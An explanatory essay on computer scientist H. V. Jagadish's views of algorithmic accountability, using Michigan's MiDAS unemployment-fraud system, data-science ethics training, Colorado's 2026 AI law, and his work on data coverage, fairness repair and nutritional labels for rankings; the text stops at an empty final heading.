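# H. V. Jagadish on algorithmic accountability: who is responsible when an algorithm does harm

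## Who does Jagadish hold responsible when an algorithm causes harm?

Algorithmic accountability is a field of computer ethics concerned with who must answer for decisions software makes about people. Lenders use such software to approve mortgages, employers to sort job applicants, and government offices to look for benefit fraud. Researchers call it an automated decision system when it uses data about people to make, or help make, decisions that matter to them. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, whether or not it built the system. Data scientists choose the data, build the model or interpret the results. Accountability is the duty to report, explain or justify a decision and to put right the harm it does. Redress is a way for the person harmed to challenge the decision and have it corrected.

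H. V. Jagadish, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, holds people and organisations responsible when an algorithm causes harm, never the algorithm itself. He began in database research. After a doctorate at Stanford, he worked for many years at AT&T, eventually heading its database department, and joined Michigan in 1999. On his university home page, he says that all his research involves usability. He explains that a precise but very complex database design is of little use because most people will never learn it well enough to ask what they want to know. In his later work on ethics, he brings the same concern for non-experts to fairness, transparency and the validity of data. He now directs the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society and teaches a free online course on data science ethics.

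### Michigan hands fraud detection to a computer

In October 2013 the unemployment agency in Jagadish's state switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's Auditor General had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). MiDAS cost $47 million. As the agency adopted it, managers laid off a third of the staff, including nearly all the fraud investigators (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*).

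MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their former employers and flagged differences in earnings, or in the reason for leaving a job, as possible fraud. By default, the agency presumed that the claimant had deliberately misreported.

Some of these mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. MiDAS spread an employer's wage total for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then lost the job. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the worker appears to have concealed income in the eight weeks for which they truthfully reported no pay.

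Claimants then had ten days to answer a questionnaire. Accounts differ on how it reached them. Gilman describes the agency posting it to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to open, since MiDAS searched as far back as six years. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers*, a magazine feature that includes an interview with Jagadish, reports that it was sent to addresses that were often years old. Failing to respond led to an automatic finding of fraud. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, explained in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that certain answers to the multiple-choice question did too. A claimant then had thirty days to protest before the finding became final and the state could start collecting, chiefly by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

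In 2014 MiDAS produced a finding that Brian Russell, an electrician from western Michigan, had received $4,300 too much. Michigan's standard 400 percent penalty added $17,200, and with 12 percent interest the bill came to about $22,000. The state took more than $10,000 of it from his tax refunds in 2015 and 2016. Russell learned of the finding only when the 2015 refund failed to arrive. He cut back on treatment for his diabetes and lived for a time in a friend's basement. When Michigan Engineering told his story, the agency had still not explained why it thought he had committed fraud.

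### How many findings were false

Michigan Engineering says that about 50,000 people were accused and that more than 90 percent of the accusations were false. The first figure is right, but the second comes from an early, partial review. Carr and Gilman both repeat the percentage, even though a better figure exists.

In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review ended the following August. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff reviewed 62,784 cases in which the claimant had never appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had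 made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had looked at the case after the computer flagged it, or roughly 70 percent overall.

The agency explained that in most reversals, the claimant had received money that he or she was not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. Only the accusation of fraud and the resulting fourfold penalty were wrong.

Nearly half of the findings that an investigator had handled, 44 percent, were reversed on review. That is lower than the other group's 85 percent, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. An interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives part of the reason for the reversals. Of the findings reversed by then in cases with some staff involvement, 72 percent had rested on averaged quarterly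 wages, and a person who checks a computer's conclusion against the same bad number the computer used will often agree with it.

### "The algorithm did it"

Jagadish gives his most general answer in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a document for developers and product managers that he signed with twelve other researchers, including Diakopoulos, Friedler and Arenas. They argue that because people design algorithms and the data that drive them, "there is always a human ultimately responsible" for the resulting decisions, and "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. They apply this to machine learning too, where a developer might most plausibly plead ignorance because the software derives its own rules from examples.

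The paper sets out five principles: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. It does not discuss MiDAS, which is a hard test for these principles because the system was crude. Much of what went wrong involved a default presumption and simple division.

By responsibility, the authors mean that people outside the organisation need a visible route to redress, and someone inside it must have the job of fixing problems promptly. In an article excerpted by The Living Library, two of the lead authors add that they are not making a statement about legal responsibility. They are concerned with whether anyone has the authority to change things.

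On paper, Michigan had both an appeals process and a named official. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. A federal judge noted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the name of Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, appeared on the fraud questionnaires and determinations under the words "authorized by". She received updates on the project every week or two and could approve changes to it, but she testified that she knew of no "issues" with the system. Claimants who phoned might reach the collections unit, whose head had no power to stop collection. The unit's staff told anyone with a question about the finding to hang up and call a different number. So the agency could point to a responsible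 official, but a wronged claimant still could not reach anybody whose job was to help. The authors' wording guards against this because it ties the named role to timely remedy, so an organisation cannot meet the requirement just by putting a director's name on a form.

The authors use explainability to mean that an organisation can tell the people affected, in non-technical terms, why a decision was made and what data drove it. Russell received no such explanation. Carr reports that when claimants fought their cases, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings. The federal judge's view was more mixed. He thought the notices announcing a finding adequately described why the agency believed it had overpaid. But he thought the earlier questionnaires did not make clear to recipients, who had ten days to defend themselves, that they were accused of fraud.

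The document would have helped most with accuracy. It recommends that developers log every source of error, work out the realistic worst case, check a random sample of the data by hand early on, and publish the error rate. Checking whether data and a model are fit for a particular decision is called validation. Gilman traces some of the false findings to records that the agency failed to convert properly from its old computer system, and to paper documents that were never entered into MiDAS. Checking the inputs by hand could have caught either problem. If the agency had also checked results, a small sample would have been enough. At the error rate the state later admitted, about 85 of 100 computer-made findings would have been wrong, which one clerk could have discovered before launch.

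MiDAS had run for nearly two years by the time it faced outside scrutiny. The Auditor General published a critical report in June 2015. In August the agency turned off the automatic findings, after staff told Moffett-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often. In September a federal labour official wrote to her that an automated system may not make such determinations, which she disputed. For auditability, Diakopoulos and colleagues want any interested outsider to be able to probe a system much sooner, through documentation and an interface that accepts test queries. Legal aid offices had received a flood of calls soon after the launch, and with such an interface their lawyers could have submitted invented claims and seen the system label honest ones as fraud.

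The fairness principle fits the MiDAS case badly. It concerns whether an algorithm has discriminatory or unjust effects "when comparing across different demographics", and it comes with a recommendation to calculate error rates for each group. That is a sound test for a system that treats women worse than men, but a system that wrongs nearly everybody at the same rate would pass it. On the evidence here, MiDAS was unfair because of its presumption against claimants as such, which a comparison among claimants would not reveal.

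To make organisations act on all this, the authors propose a Social Impact Statement. They want it revisited at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and made public when the system goes live. It must answer questions such as who is responsible if the product harms its users, what recourse those users will have, and who can order changes at each stage. It should also name a person to be responsible for the algorithm's social impact. The authors want "algorithm creators" to write the statement, though it is not obvious who they were in Michigan.

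### The agency and its suppliers

When Michigan Engineering asked Jagadish about MiDAS, he said, "Often, the person running the algorithm isn't the person who wrote it." He added that a buyer such as Michigan's government has little choice but to trust what its supplier tells it. He proposed a "nutritional label", a short standard summary of what goes into an algorithm and how its results behave, so that officials would know what they were approving.

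This description fits many software purchases, but it understates Michigan's responsibility, because the state asked for the feature that did the damage. Its request for proposals required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and could decide cases on existing information when a party failed to reply. Officials reading a label would have found a feature they had already requested.

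The state had help writing the order, though, from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm it had hired to manage the project. The agency followed CSG's recommendation to average earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, but ignored its advice to reword the questionnaire to make clear that it concerned fraud. A second firm, FAST Enterprises, adapted its off-the-shelf software into MiDAS and configured almost all of it. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees helped write the deficient forms. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had objected to the automatic logic for finding fraud and that his objections "went unheeded".

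Several claimants sued both firms and agency officials in federal court. FAST argued, among other things, that MiDAS was not a "person" under the civil rights statute. The judge quoted an earlier appeals ruling in the same case, "MiDAS did not create itself", and called the argument an attempt to deflect blame onto a computer system. FAST's argument closely resembles the excuse that Jagadish and his co-authors had ruled out. In 2021 the judge held that the evidence against both suppliers was strong enough to go to a jury. He reasoned that a firm can still be liable if it was one of several contributors, or if a state agency took the final step, so long as the agency's conduct was foreseeable. He found the case against FAST weaker because it may have had little control over the agency's policies.

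The case never reached a jury. In June 2023 the appeals court dismissed the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey under qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields officials from damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the judges noted that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. They declined to decide whether the forms had violated the Constitution. In January 2024 the two suppliers settled, for $120,000 and $60,000 by Gilman's account. Lawyers for each said their client would have won at trial. FAST's lawyers also said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company "was not responsible for any of the alleged harms", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

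The state paid much more. A 2017 federal settlement required it to have people review fraud allegations, and the agency began refunding $20.8 million. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could recover money for what they had suffered (Michigan Public, 2022). The state settled that autumn for $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), or about $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency estimates that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Most of them fell outside the settlement, which covered people whose money the state had taken without first giving them a chance to be heard.

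The public paid for nearly all of the repair, no official paid damages in the federal case, and no court determined the suppliers' share of the blame. The *Principles* would not have settled how to divide the blame either. Under the *Principles*, some human is always responsible, which rules out blaming the machine but still lets the agency, CSG and FAST blame one another, as the two firms did.

On his home page, in text from 2024 or later, Jagadish leans towards holding the makers responsible. He discusses automated decision systems, artificial intelligence and data science together, without distinguishing older systems from newer AI, and says that data scientists have "a responsibility to ensure our inventions are used ethically". The word "used" makes builders answerable for what a customer does with the product after delivery. In the Michigan case, that standard would not excuse FAST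 for following the agency's instructions. It is less clear what it would have required of Geskey, who says he objected and lost, or of CSG, which gave the agency good advice about the questionnaire and very bad advice about wages.

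## Why does he rely on a professional code more than on regulation?

Jagadish prefers a professional code mainly because he expects laws to come late and cover the wrong things. He also thinks data scientists understand their own methods better than legislators do. He makes this case in "Data Science Ethics", an online course that opened on edX in May 2016 and enrolled more than 4,500 people in its first run, according to Joyce in *Building an Ethical Framework*. Shortly before the launch, he told Gardiner in *Impact of Data Science* that many technologists shut themselves in "a narrow technology box" and ignore what their work does to people.

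### Two rules for data scientists

The course, which is also on Coursera, starts with what Coursera calls "simple utilitarian ethics". Utilitarians judge an action by how much good it does overall. Students may disagree, but according to the course description, they should set counter-arguments aside so that everyone can start from common ground.

Slides by Samir Badrawi, a lecturer at Al-Mustaqbal University in Iraq, are based on Jagadish's lectures and give more of the reasoning. Badrawi, in *Data Science Ethics*, defines ethics as rules that people follow voluntarily because everyone is better off for it. If every herder in a village puts extra sheep on the shared field, the grass soon runs out. So a herder should accept a limit when he loses less by keeping to it than he gains from the others keeping to it. Strictly, that is a test of mutual advantage, whereas a utilitarian would add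 up gains and losses across the whole village and might accept a rule that ruined one herder. Either way, a herder does best if everybody else obeys and he cheats, so the course opens with a good reason for having laws. Badrawi concedes that "not everyone will be ethical" and that laws may therefore have to enforce ethical behaviour.

The later modules cover informed consent, data ownership, privacy, anonymity, data validity, algorithmic fairness and effects on society. Jagadish then reduces these to two rules, "do not surprise" and "own the outcomes". According to Badrawi, in *Code of Data Science Ethics*, the first rule covers who owns data and what they may use it for. The second covers whether the results are valid and fair, and how they affect society.

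The rule "Do not surprise" fills a gap left by the earlier modules. Jagadish teaches that informed consent works badly for online customers and for studies of old records. Ownership does not help much either, because data about a person usually belongs to whoever collected it, as a student recorded in *Data Science Ethics Notes* (2019). The rule relies instead on the context in which someone handed the data over. A patient may not mind if a hospital uses old records for medical research, but would be startled to find them on sale. The rule protects people less as they come to expect less privacy, because those who assume that every app tracks them are no longer surprised when one does.

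### Filling in a blank box

Jagadish told Joyce that data scientists make many consequential decisions every day, including how to deal with missing values. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose model approves anyone earning more than $40,000. Of these, 800 are salaried, and their recorded incomes average $50,000. The other 200 are self-employed, have no payslip and leave the income box blank. Half of them actually earn $50,000 and half earn $20,000.

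The quickest fix is to fill each blank with the average, $50,000. All 200 applicants then pass, including 100 who earn $20,000 and may be unable to repay. If the blanks are filled with zero instead, the lender rejects all 200, including 100 who could have afforded the loan. If the model gets all the salaried applicants right, it is correct for 900 of 1,000 people under either method, a respectable-looking 90 percent, but wrong about half of the self-employed.

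To take responsibility for that outcome, the data scientist has to find out why the boxes are blank. She could ask some of the 200 for tax returns, and count errors separately for people whose income was missing. Waiting to see who repays would be a poor substitute because it would reveal the bad loans but not the bad refusals, since people who never got a loan have no repayments to check. The best fix may be to change the form rather than the model, so that it accepts a tax return instead of a payslip.

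Responsibility gets harder to trace when the data scientist uses somebody else's tool to fill in the blanks. In *Panel*, an outline for a conference debate, Jagadish and three co-authors asked who is to blame if a data-cleaning algorithm makes the mistake and its makers promised only a "best effort" (Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues, 2018). They left this as a question for debate. Under Jagadish's second rule, the person who chose the tool would at least have to answer for what it did to the applicants.

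### The tape-recorder sign

According to Badrawi's slides for the final module, Jagadish's view is that "Regulation is not the answer." Technology changes faster than regulation, so abusers can carry on while complying with outdated rules. His example is a sign at an amphitheatre that bans unauthorised tape recorders and cameras. Someone who records the concert on a phone has probably not broken the rule as written. He concludes that data scientists should "own our own destiny" and not leave corporate lawyers to define the rules for them. Some of the wording may be Badrawi's own, but another student of the course, Kitazawa (2022), in *It "Was" Ethical*, also reports that Jagadish stressed an individual code because regulation tends to come later.

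The sign is a weak example, though, because whoever wrote it named two devices when they meant to stop people recording. "No recording" would have covered phones even before they were invented. The example supports writing rules about what people do, which legislators can do too.

Jagadish also accepts that ethics can lag behind technology. He told Gardiner that it is "unfair and progress-impeding" to make inventors deal with consequences that are hard to identify, and that guidelines become crucial as a technology matures. A professional code developed on that schedule may not appear much sooner than a law.

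His argument from expertise is better. In *CRA Board Member Highlight*, he writes that only technical people understand the algorithms, so if they keep quiet, society will make less informed decisions. But this is at least as good a reason for data scientists to help write laws as to rely on a code.

In 2016 Jagadish gave law little part in the remedy. That June he told an audience in Hong Kong that society needed a framework for analysing the effects of big data, a consensus on ethics, and technical solutions, according to HKU's *William Mong Distinguished Lecture* (2016). In the autumn he discussed Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about how data-driven systems hurt poor people and minorities. He told Joyce that he saw ethically trained data scientists as "the primary solution" to those harms. A White House report from the same autumn, which O'Reilly quotes, was more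 cautious. It said that ethical training was necessary but that "ethics alone is not sufficient", and that technical tools were needed too.

Jagadish admitted to Joyce that sometimes "we cannot get to a win-win", because the ethical path conflicts with "other pressing requirements". He said such conflicts "will need to be worked out" and that the course would at least help to frame the discussion, but he did not say who should prevail.

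### When the data scientist already cares

Barocas and Boyd (2017), in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, interviewed data scientists and found that many already agonise over how to handle incomplete data and what error rates to tolerate, much the same daily choices that Jagadish lists. These data scientists tend to call this doing the job well, and when asked about "ethics" may reply that it is not their area. If the interviews are typical, a lack of concern causes less of the harm than O'Neil's readers might think, and training would prevent less of it than Jagadish hopes.

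Some of the trouble comes from conflicting values. Barocas and Boyd give the example of a risk score that American courts use when deciding who should wait for trial in jail. Data scientists working with the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that the score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups.

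Both can be right. Suppose that 50 people in one group of 100 will reoffend, and 20 in another group of 100. In each group, the tool flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. Those errors fall on 20 percent of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, but only 5 percent of the 80 in the second. To close that gap, the tool's designers would have to make the groups less equal on one of the other two measures. A well-trained data scientist will expect this trade-off, but her training does not give her the authority to decide which defendants should bear the errors.

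Green (2018) goes further in *Data Science as Political Action*, arguing that even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score could make an unjust system look legitimate and so hold back deeper reform. He also argues that ethics codes rarely include any way to hold violators to account, and that technology companies have used talk of ethics to fend off regulation. He cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, did not change their behaviour. This is only modest evidence against Jagadish, who offers a whole course rather than a page to read. The lack of enforcement is a stronger objection. Badrawi's slides compare data scientists with doctors and lawyers, but nobody needs a licence to build a model. A doctor can lose her licence and a lawyer can be disbarred, and both penalties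 have the force of law.

A further problem is that a code may not bind managers. DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist who favours a code, points out that hospital administrators may never have taken the doctors' oath and may be quite willing to sell patients' data (Patil, in *Is there a data science code of ethics?*). Suppose the lender's data scientist reports the blank boxes and her manager launches the model anyway. She can object in writing, refuse the work, resign, or go to a regulator or a journalist. Geskey, the lawyer who objected to MiDAS from a senior post in the Michigan agency, could not stop it. The herders' test shows why she might give in. People benefit from following a rule when others follow it too, but if she resigns, she alone suffers for it, and the lender can hire someone less particular. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) similarly objects that oaths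 for data scientists put the responsibility on workers while their companies seldom accept any, though it still thinks an oath could help alongside outside regulation.

Some executives bias their systems deliberately. In the 1980s travel agents noticed that Sabre, American Airlines' booking system, often listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and cost more. American's chief executive, Robert Crandall, readily admitted this to Congress and asked why he would build such a system if he could not rig it. According to Michigan Engineering, Sabre became transparent only after a federal order in 1984.

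### Who cleaned up the factories?

In 2019 Jagadish told Michigan Engineering that he expected algorithms to follow the same course as industry. Early factories caused "tremendous pollution", people came to recognise the need to control it, and much technical work followed. He predicted that over the next several years data scientists would likewise adopt practices that do as little harm as possible.

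This leaves out the laws that made factory owners use the technical work. In 1836, William Gossage patented a tower in Britain for washing acid gas out of the fumes from soda works. Many works still released the gas until the Alkali Act of 1863 required them to capture 95 percent of it and provided for inspectors to check. In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent before they had a proven way to do it. After some delay to the deadlines, they met most of the requirement with catalytic converters.

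Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), the economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker estimate that most of the fall came from stricter environmental regulation, not from trade or rising productivity. Other countries and periods may differ, but the comparison with pollution does not favour a remedy that leaves out law.

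### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's AI legislation shows more directly that Jagadish is right about law being slow. The state replaced its 2024 AI act on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The old act never took effect, and the new one applies from January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026)). That is more than thirteen years after Michigan switched on MiDAS.

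He is less right that regulation addresses yesterday's technology. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Colorado's law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. It applies to important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. That definition could cover both software as crude as MiDAS and AI models that nobody has built yet. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) likewise describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results.

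Deployers must notify people before using such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, describe the part the technology played, and tell the person how to ask for a human review. People may also correct wrong data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan. A self-employed applicant whose blank box had become a zero would see the zero and could dispute it.

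Jagadish's worry that abusers can hide behind compliance holds up better. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so people cannot sue under it themselves. Until 2030 a company also gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The act exempts tools such as calculators and databases and covers others only if they "materially influence" a decision. Officials spent the autumn working out what that means. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase that business groups find too vague to plan around (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A careless lender could escape enforcement through some of these gaps. But the gaps come from political choices about who may sue and how strictly to enforce, and a faster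 legislature might have made the same choices.

### What Jagadish could answer

He could first point out that the word "primary" leaves room for law to be secondary. No legislator will prescribe how a data scientist should fill in a blank income box, and a regulator will probably never hear about the choice. Barocas and Boyd themselves say that data scientists are often best placed to deal with ethical problems because they are closest to the work, though they need outside help.

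He could add that a law needs some prior agreement about what is wrong. His course uses spam as an example. In 1994, when people were still exploring what the internet was for, two Arizona immigration lawyers advertised their services in every online forum they could find. Today no reputable business would admit to spamming, largely because people share a disapproval of it. That disapproval has never had much effect on spammers with no reputation to lose.

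This is a good argument for training data scientists in ethics, but not for relying mainly on them. They can act on their training only if their employer wants the right answer or has to produce it. From January, a Colorado lender will have to show rejected applicants the data it used, which gives its managers a reason to listen when an employee asks about the blank boxes.

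## What does he want checked and disclosed?

Jagadish wants data scientists to check their data at every stage, including after launch. He also wants vendors to publish nutritional labels like the one he suggested for MiDAS. In *Responsible Data Science* (2019), the abstract of a keynote he gave in Melbourne, he complained that researchers had answered calls for fairness almost entirely with work on the algorithm that scores or classifies people. He argued that responsibility extends to the whole data pipeline, from collecting and cleaning data to modelling, decisions and later use.

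Michigan's fraud software, for example, averaged wages before it compared anything. A reviewer who tested only the comparison would have found it working correctly, because the two figures did differ.

He made the argument at greater length in two joint articles, both called *Responsible Data Management*. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2020) wrote the original for database researchers, and Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues (2022), including Jagadish, revised it for computer scientists in general. They criticise most work on fairness for dealing only with the "last mile" of data analysis. They argue that the choices people make while collecting and preparing data strongly affect how fair a system is, and that its builders remain responsible for it after launch.

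### Before the software ranks anyone

Both articles use hiring as their example. An employer may use software at every step, from advertising a job and screening applications to interviewing some applicants and making a selection. The 2020 article quotes the researchers Bogen and Rieke, who point out that such tools rarely decide to hire anyone but "often automate rejections".

In the 2022 paper *Responsible Data Management*, an imaginary data scientist, Ann, works for a job-matching website. Some users leave their years of experience blank, so she fills each blank with the most common answer, a standard option in her software. Then she notices that the site often steers older users towards jobs that pay less than they would expect. Older users had left the box blank more often, perhaps because they feared age discrimination. If the most common answer is three years, the site treats a woman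 with thirty years' experience who left the box blank as a near-beginner and underestimates the salary she wants.

Ann's code treated everyone identically. That is why Stoyanovich and colleagues argued in 2020 that running the same code for every candidate is not enough to show that an employer was fair.

Other preparation steps can remove people from the data. A program may convert names into numbers using a ready-made table that lacks rare non-Western names. If the data scientist then deletes every record without a match, she may lose many people from particular ethnic groups without having looked at ethnicity. The 2022 article describes mlinspect, a tool that Grafberger and colleagues built to trace how each step changes the make-up of the data. It could show her which step removed those people, but only if somebody had recorded their ethnicity. The law may restrict employers from asking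 about it, and applicants may decline to answer.

Some problems arise only once people use the system. If hiring managers trust software that favours one kind of applicant, those applicants get the jobs, and their records may then be used to train the next version to recognise good employees. Somebody therefore has to keep checking who gets hired. The authors say that accountability "always rests with a person". They add that this person may be a decision-maker, a regulator, a business leader or a software developer, which makes the rule no easier to apply than the *Principles* were to Michigan's agency and its suppliers.

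### Four women over sixty

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) offers a check that a data scientist can run before building a model. It tests coverage, which means whether a dataset has enough examples of each group, including groups defined by a combination of traits. A pattern describes each group by fixing some traits and leaving the rest open. "Women over 60", for example, fixes sex and age but leaves race open. The data scientist sets a minimum count, and the software finds the patterns that fall short. A rule of thumb from statistics puts the minimum at about 30.

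Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, including 500 women and 100 people over 60. Both groups easily have enough records. But 96 of the people over 60 are men, so only four are women, and a model will have to base its predictions about women over 60 mostly on data from older men and younger women. Any narrower group, such as widowed women over 60, must also have too few records, so the software reports only the broadest group that falls short. A full list would be too long for anyone to use.

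This test depends on the absolute number of people from each group, so proportional representation may not be enough. If a group makes up 0.2 percent of the population, a perfectly representative sample of 5,000 people will contain only ten of its members.

Jagadish and his coauthors tried the check on ProPublica's data about 6,889 criminal defendants, using sex, age group, race and marital status, with a minimum of only 10 people. Every trait passed on its own, but 65 combinations fell short, 19 of them involving just two traits. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once, so a model could easily learn to predict that the next one would too.

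To see whether such gaps do harm, they trained a model to predict who had reoffended, using data that left out all 100 Hispanic women. Its predictions were correct for 76 percent of defendants overall, but for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women set aside for testing. As they added the other 80 women to the training data in stages, accuracy for Hispanic women rose, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent. With only 20 test cases, each prediction changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, so the experiment is stronger evidence that gaps matter than for 30 or 40 as the right minimum.

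Having few records of a group doesn't always do the same damage. In a similar test, with the relevant records left out of the training data, the model was right about 39 percent of women whose race was recorded as "other" and 59 percent of men in that category. The authors infer that these men behaved more like the defendants in the training data. They want someone who knows the field to decide which gaps in the data matter.

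The obvious remedy is to collect more records, and the authors' software identifies which ones would fill the most gaps at once. But the source of the new records may matter. According to *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, a study of intensive care, adding data from other sources can have volatile effects on a model's performance for particular groups. The benefit of a larger sample competes with the harm from mixing in data that differ from the original.

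### Repairing the data

Jagadish says in the abstract of a later keynote, *Detecting and Fixing Unfairness in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2024), that most causes of unfair bias "have to do with the data". He proposes examining both the data and the results.

In *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, published that year, Lin, Gupta and Jagadish start from groups that a model treats unfairly and look for the cause in the training data. One of their examples comes from the ProPublica data. Among defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, 882 had reoffended and 397 had not, a ratio of 2.2. In the neighbouring groups, which differed only in age or only in number of offences, the ratio was 0.64. Of the people who had not reoffended, a model trained on these data wrongly flagged 96.5 percent in the first group and 27.6 percent across all defendants.

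The repair changes the training data until the group's ratio matches its neighbours'. In the version that worked best, the software would remove 384 borderline cases of people who reoffended and add 384 borderline cases of people who did not.

The authors tested the method on three datasets about income, criminal defendants and law students. To compare it with other methods, they used 45,222 census records and groups defined by race and gender. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between a group's error rate and the overall rate, multiplied by that group's size. Their repair cut unfairness from 0.0210 to 0.0055, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 79.3 percent.

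Filling coverage gaps raised accuracy a little but left unfairness at 0.0218, slightly worse than before. So having enough examples of a group does not guarantee that a model will treat it fairly. An older method called reweighing, which makes some training records count for more than others, reduced unfairness to zero and kept accuracy at 80.2 percent. On this test, it beat the new method on both measures. Lin and colleagues reply that their method does better with a larger set of protected traits, and that reweighing does not help identify what caused the bias.

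It is harder to decide whether the data need repair at all. The repair would lower the share of the 25-to-45 group recorded as reoffending from 69 percent to 39 percent. That might bring the data closer to the truth if heavier policing had inflated the original figure. But if people with more than three earlier offences really do reoffend more often, which seems likely, the repair would train the model on a false pattern.

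Nobody can settle this from the figures, as Jagadish and his co-authors acknowledge in *Responsible Data Management*. They give the example of maths scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, which differ on average between racial groups. Whether an employer should correct for the difference depends on whether it thinks the test measures ability or access to good preparation. Somebody has to state that assumption before anyone can judge the correction.

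### What goes on the label

People outside an organisation can seldom run such checks, because they don't have the data. In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich, Jagadish and colleagues (2018) say the vendor should explain the system, since it knows the system best. They built Ranking Facts, a web tool that generates a label for any ranking a user uploads. Stoyanovich and Goodman (2016) had already sketched a label, also called Ranking Facts, in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, so the idea was not Jagadish's alone, though Michigan Engineering calls the tool his labelling system.

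The label has five main parts. The recipe lists the factors in the score and the weight that the designer gave each one. The ingredients are the factors that turn out to go with a high rank, whether or not the designer chose them. Suppose an employer ranks four applicants by a skills test and an interview, each worth half:

| Applicant | Test | Interview | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 83 | 95 | 89 | 1 |
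| Ben | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Cho | 84 | 60 | 72 | 3 |
| Dee | 82 | 40 | 61 | 4 |

The recipe gives the test and the interview equal weight, but the ranking exactly follows the interview marks. Cho did best on the test and came third, while Ben did worst and came second. The test hardly affects the ranking because everyone scored between 80 and 84, whereas the interview marks run from 40 to 95. An employer who read only the recipe would think both counted equally, but one who also read the ingredients would learn that the interviewer was effectively choosing.

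The same thing happens with real data. When Yang and colleagues ranked computer science departments partly by their students' scores on the GRE, a graduate entrance exam, those scores had almost no effect on the ranking. The top ten departments had much the same scores as the rest.

Stability measures how easily small changes in the data or the weights would reorder the list. In the ranking that Stoyanovich and Goodman used, Carnegie Mellon scored 18.3 and MIT, in second place, scored 15. Between ranks 16 and 48, the gap from one distinct score to the next was usually 0.1, so a tiny change in score could move a department several places.

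The fairness part of the label uses statistical tests to show whether a chosen group gets its share of high places. In 2018 the tool could only handle a trait with two values, such as large and small departments, so it could not test for the combinations that Asudeh and colleagues worry about. The diversity part compares the mix of categories in the top ten with the mix in the whole list. In the computer science ranking, all of the top ten departments were large.

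Asudeh and colleagues would add coverage to a dataset's label. In 2022 Jagadish and his co-authors noted that people usually write such labels by hand, for a single dataset or model. They want software to produce labels as it processes the data, so that a label can describe the whole pipeline.

### The cereal box

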